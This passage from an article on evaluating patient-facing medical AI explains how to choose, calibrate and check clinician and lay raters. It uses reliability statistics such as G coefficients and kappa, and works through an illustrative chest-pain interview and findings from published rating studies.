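| "Expert" | 23 years, specialist in clinical pharmacology | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The specialist found the most errors, but the doctor with four years' experience found fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with one year's. Agreement among the three was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The researchers regarded anything under 0.667 as insufficient.

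There was only one person at each level, so the two junior doctors may have differed because one read more carefully, not because of their training. The "beginner" was also training in toxicology, which is closer to questions about drug interactions than general internal medicine is. That suggests choosing clinician raters for their knowledge of the subject and not only for seniority.

Nobody established how many errors the answers contained, so the specialist may have been better at finding errors or only stricter. If every error the specialist reported was real, the "advanced" doctor missed at least 16 of ChatGPT's 39 faulty answers. The evaluators also seem to have defined errors differently, because their comments showed that they sometimes counted omissions. All three could almost always tell which answers came from ChatGPT, which may have made them look harder for mistakes in those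 answers. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but these problems with the evaluators would arise with any model.

Doctors can also miss many errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians left two-thirds of these uncorrected, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. They were preparing messages to send, and a clinician whose only task is to look for errors would probably catch more. Still, a developer who reports that "a doctor reviewed every conversation" has not shown that the conversations were safe.

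### A chest-pain interview with one question missing

Suppose two AIs interview the same invented patient, a 61-year-old man whose chest has hurt since breakfast. He has had heartburn before, and this pain also burns. It is spreading into his left arm, which can be a sign of a heart attack, but he doesn't mention this because he thinks he slept awkwardly.

AI A asks short, friendly questions and learns when the patient's pain began and what he ate. He says that he isn't breathless, that walking doesn't make the pain worse and that he has never had heart trouble. The transcript reads like a case of heartburn. AI B asks about the same things in stiffer language, but also asks, "Does the pain radiate to your arm, neck or jaw?" The patient has to think about what "radiate" means before answering yes.

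A panel of lay raters scores both interviews for clarity. Clinicians have listed five required questions and give one point for each one the AI asked. The list and the scores are made up for this example.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| When did the pain start, and is it there now? | Asked | Asked |
| Does it spread to the arm, neck, jaw or back? | **Not asked** | Asked |
| Is he breathless, sweaty, sick or faint? | Asked | Asked |
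| Does effort bring it on or make it worse? | Asked | Asked |
| Has he had heart disease? | Asked | Asked |
| Clarity, from lay raters (1–5) | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety, from clinicians (points out of 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Average of clarity and safety | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Pass mark: all five questions asked | Fail | Pass |

AI A has the higher average score, although a clinic relying on its interview might give this man a routine appointment next week. The safety score hides the problem by counting all five questions equally, so four out of five looks good. The average then hides it further, because AI A's lead in clarity more than makes up for the lost point.

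AI B would win here if safety made up more than about 55% of the total weight, but a larger lead in clarity could reverse that result. On these scales, safety would need more than 80% of the weight to prevent any lead in clarity from making up for one missed question.

A separate pass mark avoids this trade-off. The clinicians first decide which AIs are safe enough, and the developer uses the lay ratings only to compare and improve those. AI A fails however pleasant it is to talk to. AI B passes, and the developer can use its low clarity rating to find wording to simplify, for example by replacing "radiate" with "spread".

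One interview is not enough to pass an AI, because it may ask about the arm in one interview and skip the question in the next. If it asks every required question in 60 interviews out of 60, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, a developer would need about 300 interviews without a failure.

A strict pass mark could reward an AI for asking as many questions as possible. Patients tire of long interviews, so the list should contain only questions that could lead to harm if the AI doesn't ask them, and the lay raters should say whether the interview felt too long.

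Copying the list into the AI's instructions may not help either. Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o-Mini to cover areas that doctors normally ask about, such as symptoms, medical history and examination results. The share of facts it brought out fell from 39.5% to 35.0%, and its scores fell from 0.77 to 0.61 for clarity and from 0.72 to 0.41 for empathy. A newer model with a more specific list might well do better, but the developer would still need to check the transcripts.

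### Writing the list of required questions

Clinicians should write the list of required questions before they see any of the interviews, because otherwise they may leave out questions that none of the AIs asked. Each complaint needs its own list, and some questions are required only after a certain answer. For example, if a patient reports taking blood thinners, the AI should ask about bleeding.

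It is risky to use one doctor's record of a consultation as the list. Fox and colleagues compared transcripts of consultations with 98 clinician-written notes from two collections that other researchers use as model answers. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, with an average of about 11 such differences per note in one collection and 7 in the other. This was a demanding standard, since a good note can leave out much of what a patient said. But the list needs to include what matters even when a busy doctor would have skipped it, so several clinicians should contribute.

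They also need written criteria for what counts as essential. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models how serious it would be to lose various medical details, the models agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. Two clinicians who later applied the same criteria to other findings matched the existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

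Raters should then answer a separate question about each item, such as "Did the AI ask whether the pain spreads?", because a general question like "Is anything missing?" requires them to come up with the list themselves. Fox and colleagues found that checking a list of facts one at a time helped language models detect omissions, although the models still missed most of them. Human raters may benefit more, but the study didn't test that.

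Lay raters can also help with safety if they have a list of what the AI must cover. It takes medical knowledge to decide that a chest-pain interview must cover pain in the arm, but lay raters could check whether the AI asked about it, since that mostly takes careful reading. Clinicians could then settle the doubtful cases, such as whether "Do you have pain anywhere else?" counts as asking about arm pain. The developer should have clinicians repeat a sample of the checks to see whether this works.

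Clinicians should still be able to report problems that aren't on the list, and they should say exactly what is wrong, because two judges can tick the same box for unrelated reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives an example in which a clinician and an automated judge both called a reply incomplete. The clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the automated judge cited missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

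### Blinding the clinicians and settling disagreements

The clinicians shouldn't know which AI conducted which interview. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study rated AI answers lower when they knew the source, and a clinician might also favour a well-known model. Removing names is easy when every interview comes from an AI, but it works less well when some come from doctors, as Krichevsky and colleagues found, because the AI's style is recognisable.

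The developer also needs to decide in advance how to handle disagreements between clinicians. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, ChatGPT's error rate would be at most 33% if an answer counted as wrong only when all three doctors reported an error, and at least 56% if one doctor's report were enough. The first rule can miss an error that only a specialist sees, and the second can count an answer as wrong because one doctor was mistaken. For a pass mark, it is safer to let any clinician raise a possible error, have the group discuss it, and leave the final decision to someone who knows the subject.

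### Planting errors to test the raters

The developer can find out how many errors the raters miss by adding some deliberately. Once clinicians have agreed that an interview is sound, someone introduces one known error into a copy, for example by removing the question about pain spreading to the arm or making a correct statement about a medicine false. Half the raters, chosen at random, see the original and the other half see the copy. Nobody should see both, because comparing them would reveal the error.

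Removing a question from an interview also requires removing the patient's answer, any later question that depends on it, and any other mention of the subject. If the AI's closing summary still mentions the arm, for example, a rater can tell that the subject came up, and the omission is incomplete. Fox and colleagues had this problem when they removed facts from medical notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to remove every mention of a fact failed a later check, mostly because some trace of it remained or the note no longer read naturally.

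The results should include how often clinicians raise false alarms by reporting a missing question in the original interviews, as well as how often they catch the planted errors, because a clinician who calls every interview unsafe will catch every planted error. If false alarms are common, the developer should first check whether the originals were sound.

The developer should also report the results for each type of error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had made the agent skip a laboratory check. Checking the steps against written rules caught 71% of faults overall and a majority vote of language models caught 87%, but the two methods together caught 97%. A weaker check can therefore be worth adding if it finds errors that a stronger one misses.

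The same reasoning applies to people. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed two-thirds of errors on average. If three such physicians checked the same work and their misses were unrelated, about 30% of errors would still get past all three. They would probably miss more in practice, because some errors are hard for everyone. Adding a list of required questions, or a pharmacist to check the medicines, may therefore help more than adding another similar doctor.

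Showing the planted errors to lay raters is also worthwhile. If they rate the chest-pain interview as equally clear with and without the question about the arm, the developer has direct evidence that a high clarity rating from this panel doesn't indicate whether the question was asked. Raters who read false medical advice should get a correction afterwards, since some may have believed it.

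## How many raters are needed and how to measure their agreement

Lay raters judging how clear or kind a conversation is have no right answer to find, unlike clinicians looking for planted errors, so a developer has to check whether a different panel would have given similar scores. White, King and colleagues (2022) compared scores from two kinds of lay rater in *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills by Crowdsourced Laypeople*.

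Twenty resident doctors (doctors still in specialist training) watched three short videos of an actor playing a woman whose clinic had overlooked a warning sign on her mammogram a year earlier. After each video, they recorded what they would say to her next. Eight patient advocates, who had all been through a serious medical injury, either their own or a relative's, listened to all 60 recordings. The researchers also used ratings from 42 crowd workers, who each heard four of the doctors. Both groups put themselves in the patient's place and rated each recording from 1 to 5 on six points, such as whether the doctor seemed honest and sincerely sorry.

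### Strictness and rank order

The advocates were stricter, giving the doctors an average of 3.19, compared with 3.55 from the crowd workers. But the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.82, so they ranked the doctors in much the same order. With only 20 doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.93. Judging by the variation that White and colleagues report, random noise would have limited the correlation to roughly 0.82 even if both groups had wanted exactly the same things from a doctor.

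A fixed pass mark would have hidden this agreement. Suppose a training programme requires a score of 3.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7 of the 20 doctors would pass if the advocates rated them, and about 13 if the crowd workers did.

If one panel gives the spring version of an AI 3.4 and another gives the autumn version 3.7, the AI may have improved, or the second panel may be more generous. Developers could find out which by having the second panel rate some of the spring conversations too.

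### The G coefficient

The G coefficient is a number from 0 to 1 for the reliability of a score averaged over several raters and several cases. To calculate it, researchers first work out how much of the variation in the ratings comes from each source. White and colleagues published these figures for the crowd workers, with each video counting as a case:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
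|---|---|---|
| Some doctors communicate better than others | 0.121 | 15% |
| Raters differ in strictness, or in their opinion of a particular doctor | 0.368 | 44% |
| A doctor does better in some cases than in others | 0.074 | 9% |
| Some cases get higher scores for everyone | 0.007 | 1% |
| Everything else, including chance | 0.258 | 31% |

Only the first row is what the researchers wanted to measure. The fourth affects all doctors equally, so it doesn't change their order and drops out. For *r* raters and *v* cases, the formula is:

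G = 0.121 / (0.121 + 0.368/r + 0.074/v + 0.258/(rv))

The last three terms are the noise that remains after averaging. Adding raters shrinks the first of them, adding cases shrinks the second, and adding either shrinks the third.

With 12 raters and 9 cases, the noise terms are 0.031, 0.008 and 0.002, so G is 0.121 / 0.162 = 0.75, the figure White and colleagues give. With seven raters (the number MAQuE used) and three cases, the noise terms are 0.053, 0.025 and 0.012, and G falls to 0.57. The table shows other combinations, all calculated from the published variances.

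| | 3 cases | 6 cases | 9 cases | 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 7 raters | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 12 raters | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 20 raters | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Seven raters can't get past 0.70 in this design, however many cases they judge, because their strictness never averages out.

Suppose two panels, each with its own set of cases, judge which of two randomly chosen doctors communicates better. With a G coefficient of 0.57, they would pick the same doctor about 69% of the time, and with 0.75, about 77%. By chance alone, they would agree 50% of the time.

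White and colleagues accept 0.75 as adequate. In *Video-Based Communication Assessment*, which describes how the same group built the rating system, Mazor, King and colleagues (2019) aimed for 0.80 and expected to need fewer than 15 raters. Based on the crowd workers' figures, reaching 0.80 takes about 18 raters with nine cases. Studies that use the system have often had fewer raters. *Effects of Practicing With and Obtaining Crowdsourced Feedback*, for example, had at least eight lay raters per recording.

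Crowd workers are cheap enough for larger panels. They earned $0.20 per recording, so having 12 raters judge nine cases would cost about $22 per doctor. For rating all 60 recordings, a crowd worker would have earned $12, while each advocate received a $200 gift card.

These figures are only a rough guide for other studies. The three videos were stages of a single conversation about one medical error, and doctors' scores might vary more across nine different illnesses. The 0.57 is also not an estimate for MAQuE, whose raters compared AIs side by side and judged many more conversations. Gong and colleagues don't report how many of the seven raters judged each pair or how often they agreed, so readers can't calculate MAQuE's figure from the paper.

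### Having the same people rate everything

With eight raters and six cases, White and colleagues estimate a G coefficient of 0.82 for the advocates and 0.65 for the crowd workers. Much of the gap comes from the design. White and colleagues suggest that advocates share an idea of what makes a good disclosure and notice differences between doctors more readily, which may also explain part of the gap.

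Because all eight advocates rated every doctor, a harsh advocate lowered all 20 scores by about the same amount and left the order unchanged. The crowd workers rated only four doctors each, so a doctor could rank near the bottom just because their group of raters was harsh.

The published table makes it possible to recalculate the advocates' figure as if each doctor had been given different advocates. Their differences in strictness then count as noise:

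G = 0.214 / (0.214 + 0.319/8 + 0.210/6 + 0.432/48) = 0.72

The advocates' G coefficient drops from about 0.82 to 0.72, while the crowd workers' is 0.65, so the design accounts for more than half of the original gap between the two groups.

It is harder to estimate how reliable the crowd workers would have been if they had all rated every doctor, because their figure of 0.368 combines differences in strictness with differences of opinion about particular doctors. If half of it comes from strictness, their G coefficient would rise from 0.65 to about 0.75. If nearly all of it does, as it did for the advocates, the coefficient would be about 0.87, and the crowd workers would have been at least as reliable as the advocates.

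A developer comparing two AIs should therefore have the same people rate both. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between two AIs' average scores on a 1-to-5 scale. It uses the advocates' variances and assumes that the AIs' scores vary from case to case as much as the doctors' did.

| | 9 cases | 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A separate panel of 12 for each AI | ±0.64 | ±0.49 |
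| One panel of 12 for both AIs | ±0.46 | ±0.19 |

Adding cases helps much more when one panel rates both AIs, because with separate panels, most of the remaining error comes from one panel being stricter than the other. But using one panel means more work for each rater. The advocates took an average of 116 minutes to rate 60 recordings, so rating 60 cases from each of two AIs would take about four hours per person. Raters would need several sessions, with cases from the two AIs in random order so that tiredness doesn't affect one AI's ratings more than the other's.

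MAQuE's side-by-side comparisons achieve much the same thing, since a strict rater and a generous one can both mark Left.

### More raters or more conversations

Suppose a developer can pay for 60 ratings of an AI. Based on the crowd workers' figures, the G coefficient would be 0.71 if 12 people each rated the same five conversations, and 0.91 if 60 people each rated a different conversation. The second is higher because differences in strictness average out over 60 people instead of 12.

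If each conversation gets only one rating, the developer can't tell whether a low score comes from a confusing conversation or a harsh rater, and can't measure agreement between raters. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most conversations and have a larger group of raters score a random sample of them.

Research is mixed on whether to spend a rating budget on more items or on more raters per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, a large budget may be better spent on new items than on re-rating old ones. But Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, recommend that test builders seriously consider using more than the usual three to five raters per item.

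Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings, including safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all judged by the same 123 people. The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure used. For a large set of social media comments, one rating per comment was often enough to measure agreement with the majority label. For the chatbot conversations, measures that compared the full spread of opinions worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. The spread matters for patient-facing AI because a question that confuses a quarter of readers is a problem even if most find it clear.

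Researchers overstate their certainty if they treat every rating as independent when the same people rate many items. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. (A lower p-value means stronger evidence of a difference.) For social media comments, which people rated in batches of 20, accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to as many as 2,500. Because 1,000 ratings from seven people are not 1,000 independent opinions, developers should record who gave each rating.

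### Choosing the number from a pilot

The number of raters a study needs varies a lot with the task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reported a G coefficient of 0.81 with two human raters and two writing tasks. In the table above, 12 crowd workers and 30 cases fall short of that. A small pilot is therefore a better guide to the number of raters needed than another study's panel size.

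*PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by AI, shows a simple way to do this. The researchers had people rate 30 drawings and calculated the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing, called ρ. The number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.75 is then:

raters = 3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ, rounded up

If the correlation between two raters is 0.4, five raters are needed. This rises to 12 raters for a correlation of 0.2 and 27 for 0.1. *PainterBench* needed 12 raters to judge creativity and eight to judge whether the drawing was recognisable, so it used 12 for both. In Burt and colleagues' study of English consultations, the published variances imply a correlation of 0.46 between two trained physicians, which explains why four were enough.

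A pilot of 30 conversations gives an imprecise estimate of the correlation, so it is safer to use the lower end of its confidence interval. The calculation gives the number of raters needed to score one conversation reliably. To score an AI, the developer also needs enough conversations to represent how it usually behaves.

Researchers sometimes report whether the questions on a form get similar answers, which is a different kind of reliability and doesn't show that raters agree. In *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* (Röttele, Schlett and colleagues, 2021), 32 German general practitioners and 252 of their patients rated the doctors' communication. The answers within each form were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.83 (1 is the maximum). But only 1% of the variation in scores reflected overall differences between doctors, and the G coefficient was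 0.06.

The figure is so low partly because it was calculated as if doctors' self-ratings and patients' ratings were interchangeable. But even patients of the same doctor hardly agreed, with a correlation of at most 0.08. By the *PainterBench* formula, it would take about 35 patients per doctor to reach 0.75.

### Agreement beyond chance

For labels such as "yes" and "no", or MAQuE's Left, Tie and Right, the simplest measure is how often two raters choose the same one. But raters who guess will sometimes agree, and kappa corrects for this:

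kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) shows why it helps to report both figures. In the study, 26 medical students labeled 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. Three students judged each answer, choosing one of three labels for each quality. The chance figures here are calculated from how often the students used each label.

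| | Pairs of students who agreed | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it answer the question? | 58% | 36% | 0.35 |
| Does it use evidence from the patient's notes? | 77% | 70% | 0.22 |

The students agreed more often about evidence, but their kappa was lower. They labelled 83% of the answers "yes" for evidence, so two students choosing labels at random in those proportions would agree 70% of the time. The low kappa shows that they often disagreed about which answers were the exceptions. If a panel calls nearly every question clear, its kappa for clarity may be low for the same reason, and the developer should look at the few questions that some raters found unclear.

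There are also several kinds of kappa, and readers can't judge a value without knowing which kind it is. The table uses Fleiss' kappa, which bases chance agreement on how often raters chose each label. Randolph's kappa treats every label as equally likely, so chance agreement with three labels is 33%. For the same ratings of evidence, it would be 0.65 instead of 0.22.

A comparison between AIs can be reliable even when raters often disagree about individual answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked 28 AI systems that had each answered 100 questions. When they ranked the systems by whether the answers addressed the question, using one label per answer gave nearly the same ranking as using all three labels (rank correlation 0.96). This somewhat overstates the ranking's stability, because the single labels were a subset of the three. The systems also differed widely in quality, and several good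 ones would be harder to rank.

### When physicians disagree

Physicians, like lay raters and students, can have low agreement. For *CQA-EVAL* (a method first called LongQAEval), Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to real patients' questions, written by doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. At the end, each physician judged six answers again. The first two columns of figures show Randolph's kappa, with ranges where the researchers combined the sentence ratings in two ways.

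| | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences | Physicians who repeated their own rating of a whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 | 97% |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 | 86% |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 | 47% |

The physicians agreed well on correctness, especially when they looked at one sentence at a time, because they could check each claim separately. Relevance was easier to judge from the whole answer. They agreed least on risks. Bologna and colleagues think this is because it is hard to decide what an answer should have said but didn't.

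The last column is based on only 36 repeated ratings per row, so it is weak evidence. But if physicians do change their minds about risks half the time, that is another reason to give them a checklist, which Bologna and colleagues also suggest trying.

Judging single sentences also took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Rating half the sentences was usually enough, because ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six. An AI's interview could be divided in the same way, with raters judging the clarity of individual questions and the coherence of the whole conversation, though the study didn't test this.

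### Calibrating raters

Calibration means having raters practise on the same examples before they start, to make sure they understand the task. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's study, a physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected obvious mistakes, but left a rating unchanged if the student had understood the instructions and held a different opinion.

Distinguishing misunderstandings of the scale from real differences in judgment is even more important for lay raters. If a rater thinks that 1 means "very clear", the trainer should correct them. But if a rater finds "Do you have a history of hypertension?" confusing and the trainer tells them it is clear, the panel will agree more but resemble patients less. The practice examples should therefore teach raters what the scale means and how to use the form, without giving the correct score for any real question.

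### Checking that raters pay attention

White and colleagues removed 17 of the 59 crowd workers they recruited, or 29%. Eight hadn't rated all three videos, and another eight had used no more than two of the five answer options, which can be a sign of inattention. The last disagreed with the others so much that including that worker's ratings would have lowered agreement by at least 0.1.

The loss of raters was similar in a later trial of feedback for resident doctors. White, King and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Feedback to Improve Resident Physician Error Disclosure Skills*, removed 187 of 592 crowd workers (32%) for poor-quality responses. The raters had written what they would have wanted the doctor to say. One analyst flagged responses that were generic, repetitive or copied from the form, and a second analyst confirmed every exclusion. Ten doctors were left out of the analysis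 because too few of their raters remained.

Developers should allow for such losses when recruiting. If 30% of raters are unusable, recruiting 18 people gives at least 12 usable raters about 72% of the time, while recruiting 22 does so about 96% of the time.

Removing raters because they disagree with the others will make any panel look more reliable, and the person removed may have been the only one to notice a problem. A rater who gives every recording a 3 or a 4 may be paying attention and simply find them all fairly good. The developer should choose the exclusion rules before seeing the ratings, and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

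An attention check in a study of clarity shouldn't depend on understanding the conversation. If raters have to say what the AI asked about before their ratings count, the check will remove the people the AI confused, and the remaining ratings will be too high. A plainly worded instruction such as "Choose 'fair' for this item" is better, as is repeating a conversation later to see whether the rater gives it a similar score.

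### Agreement without validity

A panel can agree because its members share a bias. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physician raters gave doctor-written answers a correctness score of 0.78 out of 1 when they judged whole answers, but 0.99 when they judged individual sentences. GPT-4's answers scored 0.92 and 0.98. The doctors' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook length for correctness. If so, the raters' fairly high agreement on whole answers partly reflected a shared preference for longer text. Alternatively, they may have marked whole answers down for omissions that they couldn't see when judging individual sentences.

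A reliable score may also measure something other than what the developer cares about. *Error disclosure* (Grossniklaus, D'Addario and colleagues, 2025) examined which elements of 102 resident doctors' responses to the same case of the overlooked mammogram went with higher lay ratings. In the first video, the patient asks whether last year's mammogram had shown any sign of her lump. Accepting responsibility went with a score 0.48 points higher, and apologising with one 0.34 points higher. Telling her about the earlier result, which experts recommend and which would answer her question, made no detectable difference (−0.03). Neither did using jargon (+0.02), although 45% of the doctors used it.

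The six items on the form covered qualities such as honesty and caring, but not whether the doctor was easy to understand. The ratings may well be valid for how sincere a doctor seems, but the overall score is not evidence of clarity. If a developer used it that way, adding raters would make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

A developer can test for this by planting jargon in a copy of an interview, just as they would plant clinical errors. For example, they could change "Have you had a fever?" to "Have you been febrile?" If both versions get the same clarity ratings, the panel isn't measuring clarity, even if its members agree closely.

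## How the conclusion changes with the raters' expertise

If raters share a bias, adding more raters like them won't reveal it. Showing the same material to a different kind of rater, such as physicians or patients, may reveal it. If the groups disagree, the developer has to work out whether expertise is the reason.

Changing the raters can change which AI scores higher, how big the gap between the AIs is, or only how high the scores are. Suppose lay raters and physicians score two AIs for clarity from 1 to 5. The table gives the lay raters' scores and three possible sets of physicians' scores.

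| | AI A | AI B | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 4.5 | 4.0 | |
| Physicians who are only stricter | 4.0 | 3.5 | The level |
| Physicians who see less difference | 4.3 | 4.1 | The gap |
| Physicians who prefer B | 3.9 | 4.2 | The winner |

If one group of raters scores both AIs higher than another group does, by about the same amount, the difference matters only if someone applies a pass mark or compares scores from different panels. The patient advocates in White and colleagues' study differed from the crowd workers mainly in this way. If the groups agree that A is clearer than B but disagree about how much, the difference matters if B is cheaper or safer, because the developer has to decide whether A's clarity is worth the extra cost or risk. If the groups disagree about which AI is clearer, the developer has to report which group found each one clearer.

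### Physicians and lay raters who answered different questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions from a Reddit medical advice forum to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models. Five physicians and ten lay raters scored the 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Highest minus lowest |
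|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians** | | | | |
| Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 | 0.08 |
| Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 | 0.54 |
| Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 | 1.21 |
| Appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 0.54 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 0.35 |
| **Lay raters** | | | | |
| Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 0.71 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 | 0.37 |
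| Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.15 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians distinguished between the models, but their figures don't really support their other conclusion, that the lay raters found all the models comparably good. On actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps), the lay raters put ChatGPT 0.71 points ahead of Gemini, a bigger gap than the physicians saw in accuracy. On ease of understanding, the lay raters ranked the models in the opposite order, with Gemini first.

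Averaging the lay raters' three scores gives 4.06 for ChatGPT, 3.94 for Claude and 3.89 for Gemini. The lay raters appear to have no preference among the models only in these averages, where ChatGPT's lead on actionability offsets its poor result on ease. The physicians hardly separated the models on logical consistency. Whether a group could tell the models apart depended a great deal on what the researchers asked.

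Physicians rated ChatGPT best on all five of their questions, while lay raters found Gemini easiest to understand. But physicians didn't rate ease of understanding and lay raters didn't judge accuracy, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the question. It seems quite likely that the physicians would also have found Gemini's answers the easiest, because a more complete answer usually takes more effort to read. If so, the reversal would have nothing to do with expertise.

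Among ChatGPT's own answers, too, the lay raters tended to find an answer harder when the physicians found it more accurate and complete, with correlations of −0.37 for accuracy and −0.38 for completeness. With only 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy correlation runs from about −0.64 to just below zero. Claude's and Gemini's answers showed no such pattern.

Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations of this kind. Eight were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance alone. Some of the eight are probably real, but it is hard to know which. The most believable is that lay raters trusted an answer more when physicians found it logically consistent (0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini, though only 0.11 for Claude), since anyone can notice an answer that contradicts itself. Trust was much less reliably correlated with accuracy (0.47 for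 Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT).

Noise also weakens these correlations. The reliability of the averaged scores was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten lay raters. With reliabilities this low, the correlation between the groups could reach only about 0.5 even if both wanted exactly the same things from an answer. A reliability of 0.75 would have required about 16 physicians and 30 lay raters, by the *PainterBench* formula. A low correlation in a study of this size is therefore weak evidence that experts and laypeople disagree.

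Gemini was the easiest to understand, but the physicians thought ChatGPT's answers were more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. It therefore makes more sense for a developer to keep ChatGPT's content and simplify the wording than to choose Gemini. The need for simpler wording may be greater than the scores suggest, because the lay raters were about 25 years old on average and all were students or graduates.

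*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that rewording can help. When the team told GPT-5 to write with more empathy, the reading grade of its answers fell by as much as 6.87 school years. Patients also preferred physicians' answers that a language model had rewritten for clarity and tone. But the team used a similarity score to check whether the meaning had been preserved, and that score can miss a wrong dose or an omission, so clinicians would have to review the new wording.

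Barone and colleagues also report that no model surpassed physicians on the expert criteria, such as accuracy, while patients preferred the rewritten answers. The team simulated the expert assessment, and the patients judged different qualities, so the result can't show whether human physicians would have preferred the same answers as patients.

### A difference that rests on one or two ratings

In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people with and without medical training to rate how easy an AI system's answers were to understand. Their system, MediClear, looks up trusted material on diabetes and has GPT-4o-mini explain it in simple language. Ten people, five of whom said they had a medical or healthcare background, used it and gave 49 ratings.

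Non-medical participants gave an average rating of 4.78 out of 5, and medical participants gave 3.50. Kafle and colleagues say this difference is expected, because simplified answers may give clinically trained readers too little information. A gap of 1.28 points is large on a five-point scale, and a reader might conclude that clinicians judge plain language poorly.

The overall average was 4.76, though, which is almost the same as the non-medical average. When a paper gives the averages for two groups and for everyone together, a reader can work out how much each group contributed:

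medical share = (non-medical average − overall average) / (non-medical average − medical average)

The medical participants' implied share of the ratings is 0.02 / 1.28, or 1.6%, which is 0.8 of a rating out of 49. If they had supplied about half the ratings, the overall average would have been about 4.15. Even one rating from each of the five would have lowered it to 4.65.

Allowing for rounding, the published averages are consistent with one medical rating, but a single whole-point rating can't be 3.50. Two ratings, such as a 3 and a 4, could average 3.50, but the non-medical average would then have to be 4.81, not 4.78. At least one published figure therefore seems slightly wrong. The form asked about medical background again after every answer, so some participants may have answered that question inconsistently.

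The medical average appears to come from one or two ratings, so it is almost no evidence of how clinicians judge simplified text. The same applies to Kafle and colleagues' finding that both groups trusted the system about equally (4.00 and 4.02). The ratings do suggest that a few people without medical training found the answers easy.

### When patients are stricter than physicians

In the Boston clinic study of Google's AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues had patients and physicians judge the same conversations on several of the same qualities. They analysed the 98 patients who chatted with AMIE and then attended their appointment. For each conversation, they took the median of the three physicians' scores.

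| Quality | Conversations given the top score by physicians, out of 98 |
|---|---|
| Noticing and addressing the patient's concerns | 98 |
| Checking the patient's understanding | 96 |
| Showing empathy | 92 |
| Looking after the patient's welfare | 96 |

Most patients also rated these four qualities favourably, but the physicians rated every one higher. Brodeur and colleagues show the patients' answers in a chart without giving the numbers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

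This result contradicts the assumption that patients are always more lenient than experts, and it is especially surprising given who took part. The patients had to be adults already registered at the clinic, with English as their main language, an account on its online portal and access to a computer, not just a phone. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. The patients analysed tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and 55% reported high health literacy.

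People like this should find a chatbot easier to use than most patients would. They also knew that a physician was watching the chat, and they talked to that physician before filling in the questionnaire, which might have encouraged politeness. They still gave lower scores than the physicians did.

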